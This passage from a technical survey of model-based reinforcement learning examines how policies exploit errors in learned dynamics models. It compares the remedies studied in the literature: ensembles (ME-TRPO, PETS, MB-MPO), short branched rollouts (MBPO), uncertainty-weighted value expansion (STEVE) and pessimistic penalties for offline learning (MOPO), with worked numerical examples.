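Averaging over uncertainty does not always make an agent cautious, either. PILCO's cost is near 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. If the pendulum is predicted with certainty to end up far from the target, the expected cost is 1. A very uncertain prediction lowers the expected cost because some of the possible outcomes lie near the target. Far from the target, minimizing expected cost therefore favors uncertain states. Deisenroth and colleagues count this as an advantage because the next real trial collects data where the model's predictions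 are uncertain.

PILCO did not scale to larger tasks because the computation needed to predict one step grows in proportion to n²E²D, where n is the number of measurements, E the number of state variables and D the number of inputs. A cart with a pole has four state variables and one action. The running robot Half-cheetah has 17 state variables and six actions, so each step takes about 83 times as much computation with the same amount of data, and about 830,000 times as much with a hundred times the data. Gaussian processes of this kind also assume that the dynamics are smooth, which is more accurate for a swinging pendulum than for a foot hitting the ground.

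### A different model at every step

Kurutach and colleagues' ME-TRPO replaces the Gaussian process with K neural networks. The networks train on the same real data and differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. At every step of a simulated run, the method picks one network at random to predict the next state. The policy can therefore exploit an error in one network only on the steps that network predicts.

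The ensemble also decides when to stop. After every five policy updates, the method runs the new and old policies in each member and computes the share of members in which the new one does better:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the policy's imagined return has improved in member k, and 0 otherwise. Training continues while more than 70% of the members show an improvement, which means at least four in an ensemble of five. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the round ends and the agent collects new real data.

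Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models with a single model. The learning curves improve steadily as the number of members grows, with the largest gains on Half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose motion is harder to model. In these tests the members both supplied the imagined steps and controlled the stopping rule, so the curves don't show how much each role contributed.

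On six simulated tasks, ME-TRPO matched model-free methods using about a hundredth as much real data. But the tasks were short, at 200 steps for Swimmer and Snake and 100 for the other four, including the humanoid. A policy has fewer chances to reach a state where the model is wrong in a short run, so this result is weak evidence of how well ME-TRPO would do on longer tasks.

The most informative experiment compared ways to get the next imagined state from an ensemble of five models. Picking a model at random for each step was the most robust across tasks. Using the mean or median prediction still allowed overfitting, and on Half-cheetah performance fell in later rounds of training. That makes sense, because taking the mean combines the five models into one fixed simulator. That simulator may be more accurate, but its errors stay in the same places, and the policy can learn where they are.

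### Planning with many imagined futures

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics*, combined an ensemble with constant replanning. Their method, PETS, uses five models, and each predicts a bell curve instead of a single next state. Each model learns from its own random sample of the log, drawn with replacement, which leaves out any given entry about 37% of the time. If the log contained one collision with a wall, one or two of the five models would probably be trained without it. The models therefore also disagree about events that are rare in the data.

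To score a sequence of actions, PETS starts 20 imagined copies of the agent, called particles, from the current state. It assigns each particle to a member of the ensemble. At each step, that member predicts a bell curve over possible next states, and PETS draws the particle's next state from it. The score is the average reward over the 20 particles. PETS uses the cross-entropy method to search for a high-scoring sequence, and the agent replans after every action.

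PETS learned four simulated tasks in under 100,000 steps each. On Half-cheetah it needed an eighth of the data of Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 of the data of Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free methods. The researchers also tested simpler versions of the model, which ranked as follows:

| Rank | Model | Represents randomness | Represents lack of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble predicting bell curves | yes | yes |
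| 2 | Single network predicting a bell curve | yes | no |
| 3 | Ensemble predicting single states | no | yes |
| 4 | Single network predicting a single state | no | no |

The middle two are close, but their order is surprising for anyone who credits the results to disagreement between members. A single network that predicted its own noise did slightly better than a whole ensemble without that ability. One possible reason is the training objective. With a single state variable, each example contributes:

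$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

A network can raise its predicted noise, σ, for transitions that are hard to predict, such as a foot striking the ground, which keeps them from dominating its training. Predicting the noise may therefore make the model more accurate overall without flagging unfamiliar behaviour to the planner. Chua and colleagues measure performance in the real task, not the gap between predicted and actual returns, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from less exploitation.

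The particles help with long plans. They spread out over many steps, and once they are far apart, changing a late action barely affects their average reward. The planner therefore effectively ignores the part of the future it can't predict. A version that followed a single predicted path lacked this protection, and its performance on Half-cheetah suffered when the horizon was too long. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on PETS and notes that its method could use any ensemble with a planner of this kind.

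### A policy that can adapt to each model

One policy that does well in every member may have to be timid, because an action that is excellent in one may be disastrous in another. Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, look instead for a policy that can quickly adapt to any member. Their method, MB-MPO, maximises the average return after one step of adaptation:

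$$\max_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{J}_k(\theta'_k), \qquad \theta'_k = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_k(\theta)$$

One method trains a policy on an ensemble of five learned models. For each model, it makes a small change to the policy's weights that raises the return in that model. It then adjusts the original weights so that the five adapted policies do well. The original policy can learn the right action where the models agree, and it learns to be easy to change where they disagree. In a simple test where an agent moved around a square, the policy changed most in the places where the models' predictions differed most.

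MB-MPO matched the performance of model-free methods with a tenth to a hundredth of the data, equivalent to 30 to 90 minutes of real experience. It also learned faster than ME-TRPO and achieved better final results on the harder tasks.

MB-MPO's advantage was clearest on long runs, where an ensemble that is adequate over 100 steps can fail. On a 1,000-step version of Half-cheetah, MB-MPO reached its best performance in all three repetitions. Learning became unstable when the adaptation step was switched off, which makes the method much like ME-TRPO. The policy sometimes learned successfully, sometimes got stuck, and sometimes lost good behaviour it had already learned.

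MB-MPO also uses exploitation to improve its models. Each adapted policy tends to exploit the errors of its own ensemble member, so Clavera and colleagues use the adapted policies to collect the real data. This yields data from regions where the models are wrong, and the next round of training corrects them. Compared with collecting data with the unadapted policy, this improved performance by 12% on Half-cheetah and 11% on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task.

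### Several ways to use the same disagreement

These methods turn disagreement into a decision in different ways, which matters in the maze. Two of the five members from before treat the wall cell as open floor. Suppose all five are right about everything else, and all five predict that an agent already inside the wall cell would move on to the goal.

| How the agent scores a route | Through the wall | Round the bottom |
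|---|---|---|
| Random member at every step | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One member per run, averaged over members | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| That average minus one standard deviation | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| Worst member | 0 | 0.53 |

Switching members at every step fails here because the agent can keep pushing. Each push has a 40% chance of being simulated by a member with the error, so the agent gets through after 2.5 pushes on average. Using one member for the whole run works because the wall never opens in three of the five members.

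Other exploits reverse that result. Suppose honest behaviour is worth 1.5 in each of five members, and an exploit is worth 10 in one member and nothing in the others, but only if that member predicts ten steps in a row. With one member per run, the exploit is worth 2 on average, so the policy learns it. With a random member at every step, the chance of drawing the right member ten times in a row is about one in ten million. Kurutach and colleagues' ablation fits this pattern, since keeping the same member for a whole run left room for the policy to overfit to one or more members. In PETS, switching members at every step or keeping one for the whole run made little difference.

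Judging a route by the lowest return that any model in the ensemble predicts stops any exploit that fails in at least one model, but one model's false alarm can also rule out a good route. In the version of the maze with a prize worth 0.18 in the bottom-left corner, suppose one model wrongly predicts that the bottom row is blocked. The worst-case return for the route to the goal is then 0, so the agent goes to the corner instead. The average return for the route to the goal is 0.42, so an agent that used the average would still take it. Clavera and colleagues similarly say that methods that seek a policy robust to every model tend to be too conservative.

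A penalty is a compromise between the average and the worst case, and its weight sets how cautious the agent is. Penalties matter most when the agent can't collect new data to find out which models in the ensemble are right.

ME-TRPO's stopping rule would also detect the error at the wall, because switching from the bottom route to the wall route raises the return in only two of the five members. The rule guards mainly against training for too long. It doesn't push the policy away from an error, and it can't detect one that four of the five members share.

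### Mistakes that every member shares

The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. They learn from the same data, usually with the same type of network, so they tend to fill gaps in the data in the same way. In the maze, all five networks might learn that pressing right always moves the agent right. Training each network on a different sample of the data doesn't help, because the data contains no collisions. Faulty records can also cause shared errors. If an ensemble had been trained on the mislabelled positions that Tian and colleagues found in the Wall data, every member would probably have learned the wrong scale.

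Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each member's estimate of a plan's return contains a shared error and an individual error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging K members reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared one untouched, so the average has an error with standard deviation √(1 + 1/K). If an optimiser picks the best-looking of 1,000 plans that are all really worth the same, it overestimates the winner by these amounts:

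| Members | With shared errors | With individual errors only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 3.55 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 3.32 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 0 |

When the members of an ensemble share errors, going from one member to five removes about three quarters of the error that an ensemble can remove, and the next 15 members add little. Disagreement between members doesn't reveal the errors they share. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

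Against an ensemble, the optimiser searches for exploits that every member overrates. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with an independent 30% chance of overrating any given exploit. The chance that all five overrate it is only 0.24%, but if the optimiser can try 1,000 different exploits, there is a 91% chance that at least one works in every member. Increasing the ensemble to twenty members would make this extremely unlikely if they were fully independent, but might not if they shared errors.

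One of Clavera and colleagues' experiments can be read as a test of shared error. In every round, they added a new random bias to the state predictions of each of five Half-cheetah models. Each bias was between zero and a set maximum, so all the biases had the same sign. With a maximum of 1, the average bias across the ensemble is about 0.5, and switching between models can't cancel it. ME-TRPO failed to learn at maximum biases of 0.5 and 1, but MB-MPO still learned to move forward, though this is a modest standard for a running task.

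### How far to trust the size of the disagreement

Even when ensemble members disagree in the places where their predictions are wrong, the amount of disagreement may not match the size of the error. An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if, for example, its 90% range contains the true result 90% of the time. If the range is too narrow, a penalty or worst case computed from it gives too little protection.

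Chua and colleagues point out that nothing in training controls the variance an individual network predicts away from the data, and that in practice it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew enormous. They fixed this by keeping each predicted variance within the range found on the training data. That prevents extreme values, but it also means that a network can't predict more noise in a strange state than it does in some familiar one, so any further warning that a state is unfamiliar has to come from disagreement among the networks.

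Chua and colleagues check their uncertainty estimates by plotting one-step predictions on the training data, and the model is more certain in well-covered regions than at the extremes. This is reassuring about familiar states, but it doesn't test the estimates where an optimiser would exploit errors. A fair test there would require running the optimised policy in the real environment.

Errors in calibration also build up over time. Suppose a model is wrong about friction, so that each predicted step is off by about 1 cm in an unknown direction. If the error is the same on every step, the prediction is off by about 25 cm after 25 steps. A method that treats the error as independent noise at each step would estimate a total error of only about 5 cm, because independent errors partly cancel. PILCO treats its uncertainty as independent between steps, and Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that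 this can make it overconfident, although in their simulations it usually was not. Picking a random ensemble member for each step has the same drawback.

Overconfidence of this kind can measurably reduce a policy's success rate. Deisenroth and colleagues compared PILCO's usual method of passing uncertainty through the model with one that is 5 to 10 times as fast but tends to underestimate that uncertainty. On the simulated pendulum task, the faster method succeeded about 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual method. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the underestimated variances.

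### Whether one model can be enough

Training K networks takes roughly K times the computation of training one. On a single graphics processor, ME-TRPO took about 10 hours on Swimmer and more than four and a half days on Ant, with most of that time spent training the ensemble. Training the members in parallel saves time but not computation. Clavera and colleagues found that each additional member brought a smaller improvement than the one before.

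*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) argues that ensembles help by smoothing the *value function*, a network that estimates the future reward from each state, and that a single model can be trained to the same effect. The paper studies MBPO (Janner et al., 2019), which trains a policy and a value function together. On the humanoid task, an ensemble of seven probabilistic models produced much better policies than a single deterministic model, although the two had about the same average prediction error. The value function was much smoother after training with the ensemble.

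Smoothness matters because it limits the damage from a small prediction error. If L is the steepest rate at which the value function V changes (its *Lipschitz constant*), then:

$$|V(\hat{s}') - V(s')| \le L\,\|\hat{s}' - s'\|$$

Suppose the model is wrong about a robot's position by 1 cm. If the value changes by at most 10 per metre, the resulting error in value is at most 0.1. If it can change by 1,000 per metre, the error can be as large as 10, and the policy may learn to exploit it. With an ensemble, the value function is trained on many slightly different next states, which smooths it as a side effect.

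The paper then describes two ways to smooth the value function directly. One limits the weights of the value network so that its output can't change too steeply anywhere. The other trains the network on slightly altered states, chosen to change its output as much as possible. On five simulated tasks, a single deterministic model with this smoothing did better than the ensemble and used less computation.

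This is good evidence that some of the benefit credited to disagreement comes from smoother value functions. But smoothing helps when the model's errors are small. A model that moves the agent through a wall makes a large error, and the states on the two sides may have very different values. Smoothing the value function enough to remove that difference would also remove the agent's reason to go around the wall. MBPO also starts its imagined runs from real states and keeps them short, so these experiments did not test the single model on long runs far from the data.

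Dropout offers another source of varied predictions. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) combines it with the trajectory sampling used in PETS. On Walker2d, the combined method's average return within 400,000 steps was 19.8% higher than MBPO's and 277.7% higher than PETS's. The comparisons are between whole systems, so the gains may not come from better uncertainty estimates.

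### Ensembles in recent agents

*Dream-MPC*, the 2026 planning method, keeps an ensemble but moves it to a different part of the system. It builds on TD-MPC2, an agent from 2024 that predicts future states with a single dynamics model and estimates later rewards with several value functions. At each step of an imagined plan, *Dream-MPC* computes a penalty from the values q̂₁ to q̂_M that these functions predict:

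$$0.01 \times \text{mean}(\hat{q}_1, \dots, \hat{q}_M) \times \text{std}(\hat{q}_1, \dots, \hat{q}_M)$$

If the predicted values average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the penalty is 5. The paper multiplies the standard deviation by the mean so that one coefficient can work for every task. But if all the values were ten times as large, the penalty would be a hundred times as large, so the balance between reward and caution still depends on the task's scale.

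Duplicating value functions adds little computation because the compute-intensive dynamics model still runs only once for each imagined step. It also addresses a known fault, since *Dream-MPC* cites recent evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates values. But multiple value functions give less protection against errors in the dynamics. If the single dynamics model wrongly predicts that the agent will pass through a wall to a familiar cell near the goal, the value functions will all assign that cell a high value. They can expose the error only if they disagree about the untested push itself.

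## Do short imagined rollouts prevent it?

Another way to limit exploitation is to use the model for only a few steps at a time, which also gives prediction errors less time to grow. MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It also uses an ensemble, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the short rollouts.

### Branching off from real states

ME-TRPO starts every imagined run at the beginning of the task, so covering a 1,000-step task would take 1,000 imagined steps in a row. MBPO uses *branched rollouts*, which start from states the agent has visited in the real environment. If the agent has walked for 600 steps, a rollout can start at step 600, and the model predicts only what happens after that.

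The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the real data so far. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Take one action in the real environment and log the result.
3. Pick 400 states at random from the real log. From each one, run the current policy in the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step, and store the results in a separate imagined log.
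4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined log.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the agent has taken 1,000 real steps, then start a new round.

The updates follow Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method. SAC trains a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in state s, and shifts the policy towards actions with high values. Leaving out a bonus for random behaviour, each transition pulls Q(s, a) towards this target:

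$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and a′ the action the policy would choose there. Each update uses the reward from one step and estimates later rewards with the value function. The rollout length k therefore determines which states the policy trains on, not how many steps of reward each update uses. Janner and colleagues point out that Dyna's original scheme amounts to k = 1.

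### Why the first bound recommends k = 0

Janner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the new policy's real return. With h for the effective horizon, it simplifies to:

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\gamma^k h^2 \epsilon_\pi + 2h\epsilon_\pi + kh(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\right]$$

J_branch is the return of a run that follows the old policy in the real environment, then switches to the new policy in the model for k steps. The old policy is the one that collected the data, and r_max is the largest possible reward.

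The quantity ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. If the old policy pressed right 70% of the time in some state, the new one presses right 80% of the time there, and the two differ less in every other state, then ε_π is 0.1. The quantity ε_m is the model's average error on the states the old policy visited. It can be estimated from a validation set, unlike the worst-case error δ in the simulation lemma.

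The term with γᵏ accounts for starting from states the old policy visited, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The term 2hε_π accounts for changing the policy and does not depend on k. The last term accounts for relying on the model for k steps. It takes the model's error under the new policy to be ε_m + 2ε_π, because the new policy may visit unfamiliar states.

Each extra imagined step lowers the γᵏ term by at most hε_π but raises the last term by h(ε_m + 2ε_π), which is at least twice as much. The penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, when the model is not used.

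The problem is the 2ε_π in the last term, which assumes that the model generalises very badly. To test this, Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error along the way. The error grew as the policy changed, but it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore replaced the assumption with an estimate based on the measured growth rate c:

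$$\epsilon_{m'} \approx \epsilon_m + c\,\epsilon_\pi$$

Using this estimate of the error under the new policy, the penalty becomes:

$$2r_{\max}\left[\gamma^k h^2 \epsilon_\pi + kh\,\epsilon_{m'}\right]$$

Now the first imagined step is worth taking whenever ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.02. Under the old assumption, the model's error is 0.22, so the best choice is k = 0. If the measured growth rate is 0.3, the error is only 0.05, and the penalty is smallest at k = 69. With an error of 0.09, it is smallest at k = 11.

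This supports using the model a little, but it isn't a useful guarantee, because the penalty at k = 69 is about 1,690, while the largest possible return in this example is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In practice, Janner and colleagues chose k separately for each task.

### Ten times less real experience

MBPO was tested on the standard 1,000-step versions of several MuJoCo tasks. On the four-legged Ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper, the one-legged robot, from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience, and Walker2d from 40 minutes.

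Some of this speed could have come from MBPO updating the policy many more times per real step than SAC normally does. Janner and colleagues tested this by running SAC with similarly frequent updates but no model. SAC learned slightly faster than usual but did not match MBPO.

They also varied the rollout length on Hopper:

| Rollout length k | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|
| Grows from 1 to 15 | Best |
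| 1 throughout | Keeps much of the benefit |
| 200 | Worse than shorter rollouts |
| 500 | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

In the best schedule, the rollout length k stayed at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then rose steadily to 15 by step 100,000. Increasing k over time makes sense because the model improves as data accumulates. On Half-cheetah and Walker2d, k stayed at 1 throughout.

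The 200-step result is the most interesting because Janner and colleagues considered the model accurate enough for rollouts of that length. Small errors may have added up in the policy's favour, or the imagined states may have been less useful for training. Comparing imagined and real returns at k = 200 would have helped show which, but the paper makes that comparison only for its normal settings.

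### What the exploitation test shows

In that comparison, the trained Hopper policy earned similar returns in the model and in the real environment, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. Janner and colleagues conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

This is good evidence that MBPO did not inflate its returns on these tasks. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plot tracks one policy's cumulative reward during a run. A hopping robot collects reward on nearly every step, so the predicted and actual totals both rise and would be highly correlated even if one rose twice as fast. The underestimation is more informative, but it doesn't rule out the model ranking policies in the wrong order, since it may have underestimated a better policy even more.

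The test also can't isolate the effect of short rollouts, because MBPO switches between ensemble members at every step and regularly retrains them on new data from the current policy. New data alone did not prevent exploitation in Kurutach and colleagues' experiments, where the Swimmer policy exploited a single model within each round. Short rollouts with new data may not be enough either, since MBPO's humanoid policies were much worse without either an ensemble or a smoothed value function. Janner and colleagues credit the combination of ensembles and short rollouts.

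### Errors beyond the last step

Shortening an imagined rollout means relying on the value function to estimate all later rewards, and that estimate can be wrong too. The last state of the rollout is a particular problem because the agent may never have visited it, and if no rollout continues from it, no update corrects its value.

In the maze with k = 1, a rollout can start from the real cell beside the upper wall, press right, and end inside the wall. No real or imagined transition starts there, so the value of the wall cell depends on how the network generalises. If the network assigns it a value of 0, the agent has no reason to go there. But if the network assigns it 0.8 because the goal is nearby, pressing right appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while the real route from the cell beside the wall is worth 0.59. The agent then walks into the wall because of an error in the value function,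 even though no rollout reached the goal through the wall.

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call such estimates hallucinated values. They propose running the model backwards from a real state to predict which states and actions could have led there, then updating the values of those earlier states. The value at the end of every imagined sequence then belongs to a state the agent has visited. In an environment they built to test the idea, the three existing forms of Dyna failed with an imperfect model, while the new one did not. They found the same pattern in three standard benchmarks.

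Running the model backwards doesn't remove false connections between real states. If the backward model predicts that the agent could have reached the goal by moving right out of the wall, and could have entered the wall from the cell beside it, the model still raises the value of walking into the wall. A backward model's predictions also depend on the policy that collected the data, because they reflect how often that policy took each route. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy.

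Short rollouts don't remove false connections either. Suppose the wall were a thin partition between two open cells. If the model missed it, a single imagined step would take the agent to a real cell near the goal, and that cell's high value would be correct. Training with k = 1 would then teach the agent to walk into the partition. New data would correct this, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't collect any. In that setting, states that rollouts reach but never start from also cause the edge-of-reach problem.

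### Weighting rollouts by their uncertainty

Model-based value expansion, another method from 2018, keeps the real transitions but uses imagined steps to improve their value targets. With H imagined steps, and ignoring the chance that the run ends early, the target is:

$$T_H = r + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \gamma^i \hat{r}_i + \gamma^{H+1} Q(\hat{s}_H, \hat{a}_H)$$

If the reward is the same on every step and γ = 0.99, the value function supplies 99% of the target at H = 0, 90% at H = 10 and 13% at H = 200. Longer rollouts therefore replace errors in the value function with errors in the model. The best H depends on the task. The developers used 10 on Half-cheetah but had to reduce it to 3 on Walker2d.

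Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, introduced STEVE, which adjusts the balance for each transition. It keeps ensembles of dynamics models, reward models and value functions, and computes the target with every combination of members at every length from 0 to H. It then averages the lengths, weighting each in inverse proportion to the variance of its estimates:

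$$T = \frac{\sum_i T_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

Here Tᵢ is the mean estimate with i imagined steps and σᵢ² is its variance. Suppose three of the lengths give these estimates:

| Imagined steps | Mean estimate | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 16 | 19% |
| 1 | 46 | 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 60 | 64 | 5% |

The combined target is 47.4. The attractive estimate of 60 has little influence because the members disagree about it.

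The error of an estimate comes from its variance and its bias, and this formula ignores the bias. Buckman and colleagues say they could not find a reliable way to estimate the bias. This matters for exploitation because an error that every member shares adds bias but no variance, so a rollout that relies on it can get a large weight.

Buckman and colleagues first tested STEVE on a chain of 101 states, using a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time. Fixed-length value expansion diverged, while STEVE learned the correct values with half as many samples as a model-free method. This shows that STEVE tolerates a bad model. But the chain has only one action, so there was no policy to optimise, and the test could not show whether STEVE stops a policy from exploiting the model's errors.

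The control tasks are a better test of that. On several of the hardest ones, including a humanoid, STEVE was the only method tested that learned much within 5 million frames. Versions that weighted all rollout lengths equally, or by a fixed rule, improved quickly at first but then fell behind the model-free baseline. On most tasks, STEVE gave about half the weight to targets that used the model. On the MuJoCo humanoid, the most complex task, that share dropped almost immediately, so much of STEVE's protection there came from hardly using the model. Some of the gain may also come from the ensemble of value functions, which the ablations don't test without a model.

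### Replanning at every step

Replanning after every action stops prediction errors from accumulating, because each new plan starts from the agent's real state. It does not correct an error that the model repeats, such as the one that keeps the maze agent pushing against the wall. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues carried out whole plans without replanning, so their results don't show how many failures replanning would have prevented.

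*Dream-MPC* suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning kept the gap between predicted and real returns small on Acrobot Swingup. This test isolates the effect of short horizons better than MBPO's does. The agent combined the planner with Dreamer, which learns a policy inside a single world model, and left out the ensemble-based penalty. It planned only 15 steps ahead and used camera images.

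But the agent was not very good at the task. It averaged 147 out of 1,000, while another version of *Dream-MPC* that received the exact state instead of images scored 596. A model can predict a weak policy's returns accurately because there is little reward to predict. The result would be more convincing if the gap had stayed small for a policy that had nearly solved the task.

The paper also examines value errors on Dog Run, where a simulated dog has 38 controls. The agent tended to earn lower returns in episodes with larger value errors. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone, −0.66 with a sampling planner and −0.59 with *Dream-MPC*'s gradient planner. *Dream-MPC* suggests that replanning reduces the effect of value errors and the gradient planner also stays closer to actions the policy would choose. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a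 stumble could cause both a low return and a large value error.

In another experiment on Dog Run, the researchers took value functions from an agent trained without planning and used them to judge runs by a much stronger policy. The value functions gave almost the same low estimate to every run, however good it was, so a short-horizon planner that relied on them would have little basis for choosing the better behaviour. Longer planning horizons did not reliably solve this, since they made performance worse on some tasks.

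### Failures on a second benchmark

Most of the evidence for MBPO came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same MuJoCo physics engine. They used one-step rollouts throughout and first confirmed that this version matched the original on six Gym tasks. On six of the Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC with the same settings learned normally. ALM, a method that generates imagined rollouts in a compressed state space, showed a similar pattern.

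Compounding error can't explain failures with one-step rollouts. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings on two tasks, but tuning didn't help. The model was poor on the tasks where MBPO failed. Its predictions were off by more than 25% even on its training data, and by more than 100% on the hopper tasks, compared with well under 25% in Gym.

These errors mostly made behaviour look worse than it was. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, so no return can be negative, yet some value functions predicted returns of around minus 100 million. Others predicted returns near zero. In the two tasks with a four-legged robot, however, imagined data made the value function overestimate more. Periodically resetting the policy and value function let MBPO learn those two tasks, but SAC with the same resets still did better on most tasks.

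Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the true simulator. MBPO improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Even an error-free model therefore did not make one-step rollouts reliably useful.

A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced much of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model. Each network predicts the next state and the reward together, although the two can have very different scales. In a squared-error loss, an error of 1 in a joint speed that ranges over 10 units adds 1 to the loss, while predicting a reward of 0 when the true reward is 0.5 adds only 0.25. The networks therefore learned the rewards badly. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, they predicted rewards near zero even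 for successful behaviour. Because 95% of the training data was imagined, these false near-zero rewards far outnumbered the real ones.

The other detail is that MBPO's networks predict the change in the state instead of the next state, which made their predictions much more uncertain on the humanoid task. Rescaling rewards and states separately, and predicting the next state directly, let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks the paper counts as earlier failures, though neither change was enough alone. With both changes, MBPO did as well as before on Gym.

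So these failures are evidence against MBPO's reliability more than against its resistance to exploitation. On the humanoid task, the model's errors gave the policy no advantage and hid rewards it could have earned. Caution about the model doesn't fix that kind of error. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods based on MBPO that filter out uncertain imagined data, one of which also lowers the rewards of uncertain transitions. Neither did better than a random policy on the humanoid task until it received the same repair.

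The repair did not work on the two hopper tasks. One cause seems to be a contact sensor. Its reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and a network that predicts a single bell curve represents such jumps badly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at making the hopper stand, but not at making it hop.

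## What can be done when no new data can be collected?

MBPO retrains its model after every 1,000 real steps, so if the policy is exploiting an error, new experience will probably expose it. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs, and can't try anything in the real environment before training ends. An optimistic error stays in the model, and further training gives the policy more chances to find it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe exploitation in this setting as the direct result of distribution shift.

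In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots inside a model learned from a million recorded steps, with no safeguard against the model's errors. The policies became about as good as those from earlier model-free methods. But on Hopper, Half-cheetah and Walker2d, the real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. An offline agent cannot detect such a fall, because its dataset contains no runs of the new policy.

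The usual remedy is *pessimism*, deliberately lowering the predicted value of behaviour the model is uncertain about. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies this by the optimiser's curse, arguing that with a fixed amount of data, only estimates that are biased downward can reduce how much the best-looking policy is overestimated.

### Charging the policy for uncertainty

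Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep MBPO's ensemble and branched rollouts but subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the price of each unit of uncertainty. The justification starts from an exact expression for the gap between a policy's imagined and real returns:

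$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The average is over imagined rollouts, and G is the amount by which one wrong prediction changes the expected value of the next state. Computing G requires the true values, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, G is at most hδ, as in the simulation lemma. Here h is the effective horizon and δ is the share of probability that the model misplaces. If u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and λ = γh, the total penalty is at least as large as the gap, so the penalised return never exceeds the real one.

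It follows that the policy with the highest penalised return, π̂, satisfies:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge \max_{\pi}\left[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi)\right]$$

The term ε_u(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along the imagined rollouts of π. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to states and actions where the model's uncertainty is low. The policy that collected the data should be one of these, so the agent should do about as well as that policy or better. The guarantee is weak when the agent is compared with an excellent policy that passes through states where the uncertainty is high.

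The guarantee holds only if u is never too small, and checking that would take data from the unfamiliar states. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator they use in practice has no such guarantee. This estimator is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. It measures how noisy the networks expect the outcome to be, not how much they disagree, so it would penalise the familiar and untried pushes of the cart on the uneven floor equally, even though the networks disagreed widely about the untried one.

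The theoretical λ also makes the penalty very large. With γ = 0.99, misplacing 1% of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

### Two actions, one penalty

Suppose a robot chooses once between a familiar action and an untried one, with λ = 2.

| | Familiar action | Untried action |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 5 | 8 |
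| Estimated uncertainty u | 0.5 | 3 |
| Penalised reward | 4 | 2 |
| Real reward, if the model is too optimistic | 5 | 3 |
| Real reward, if the model is right | 5 | 8 |

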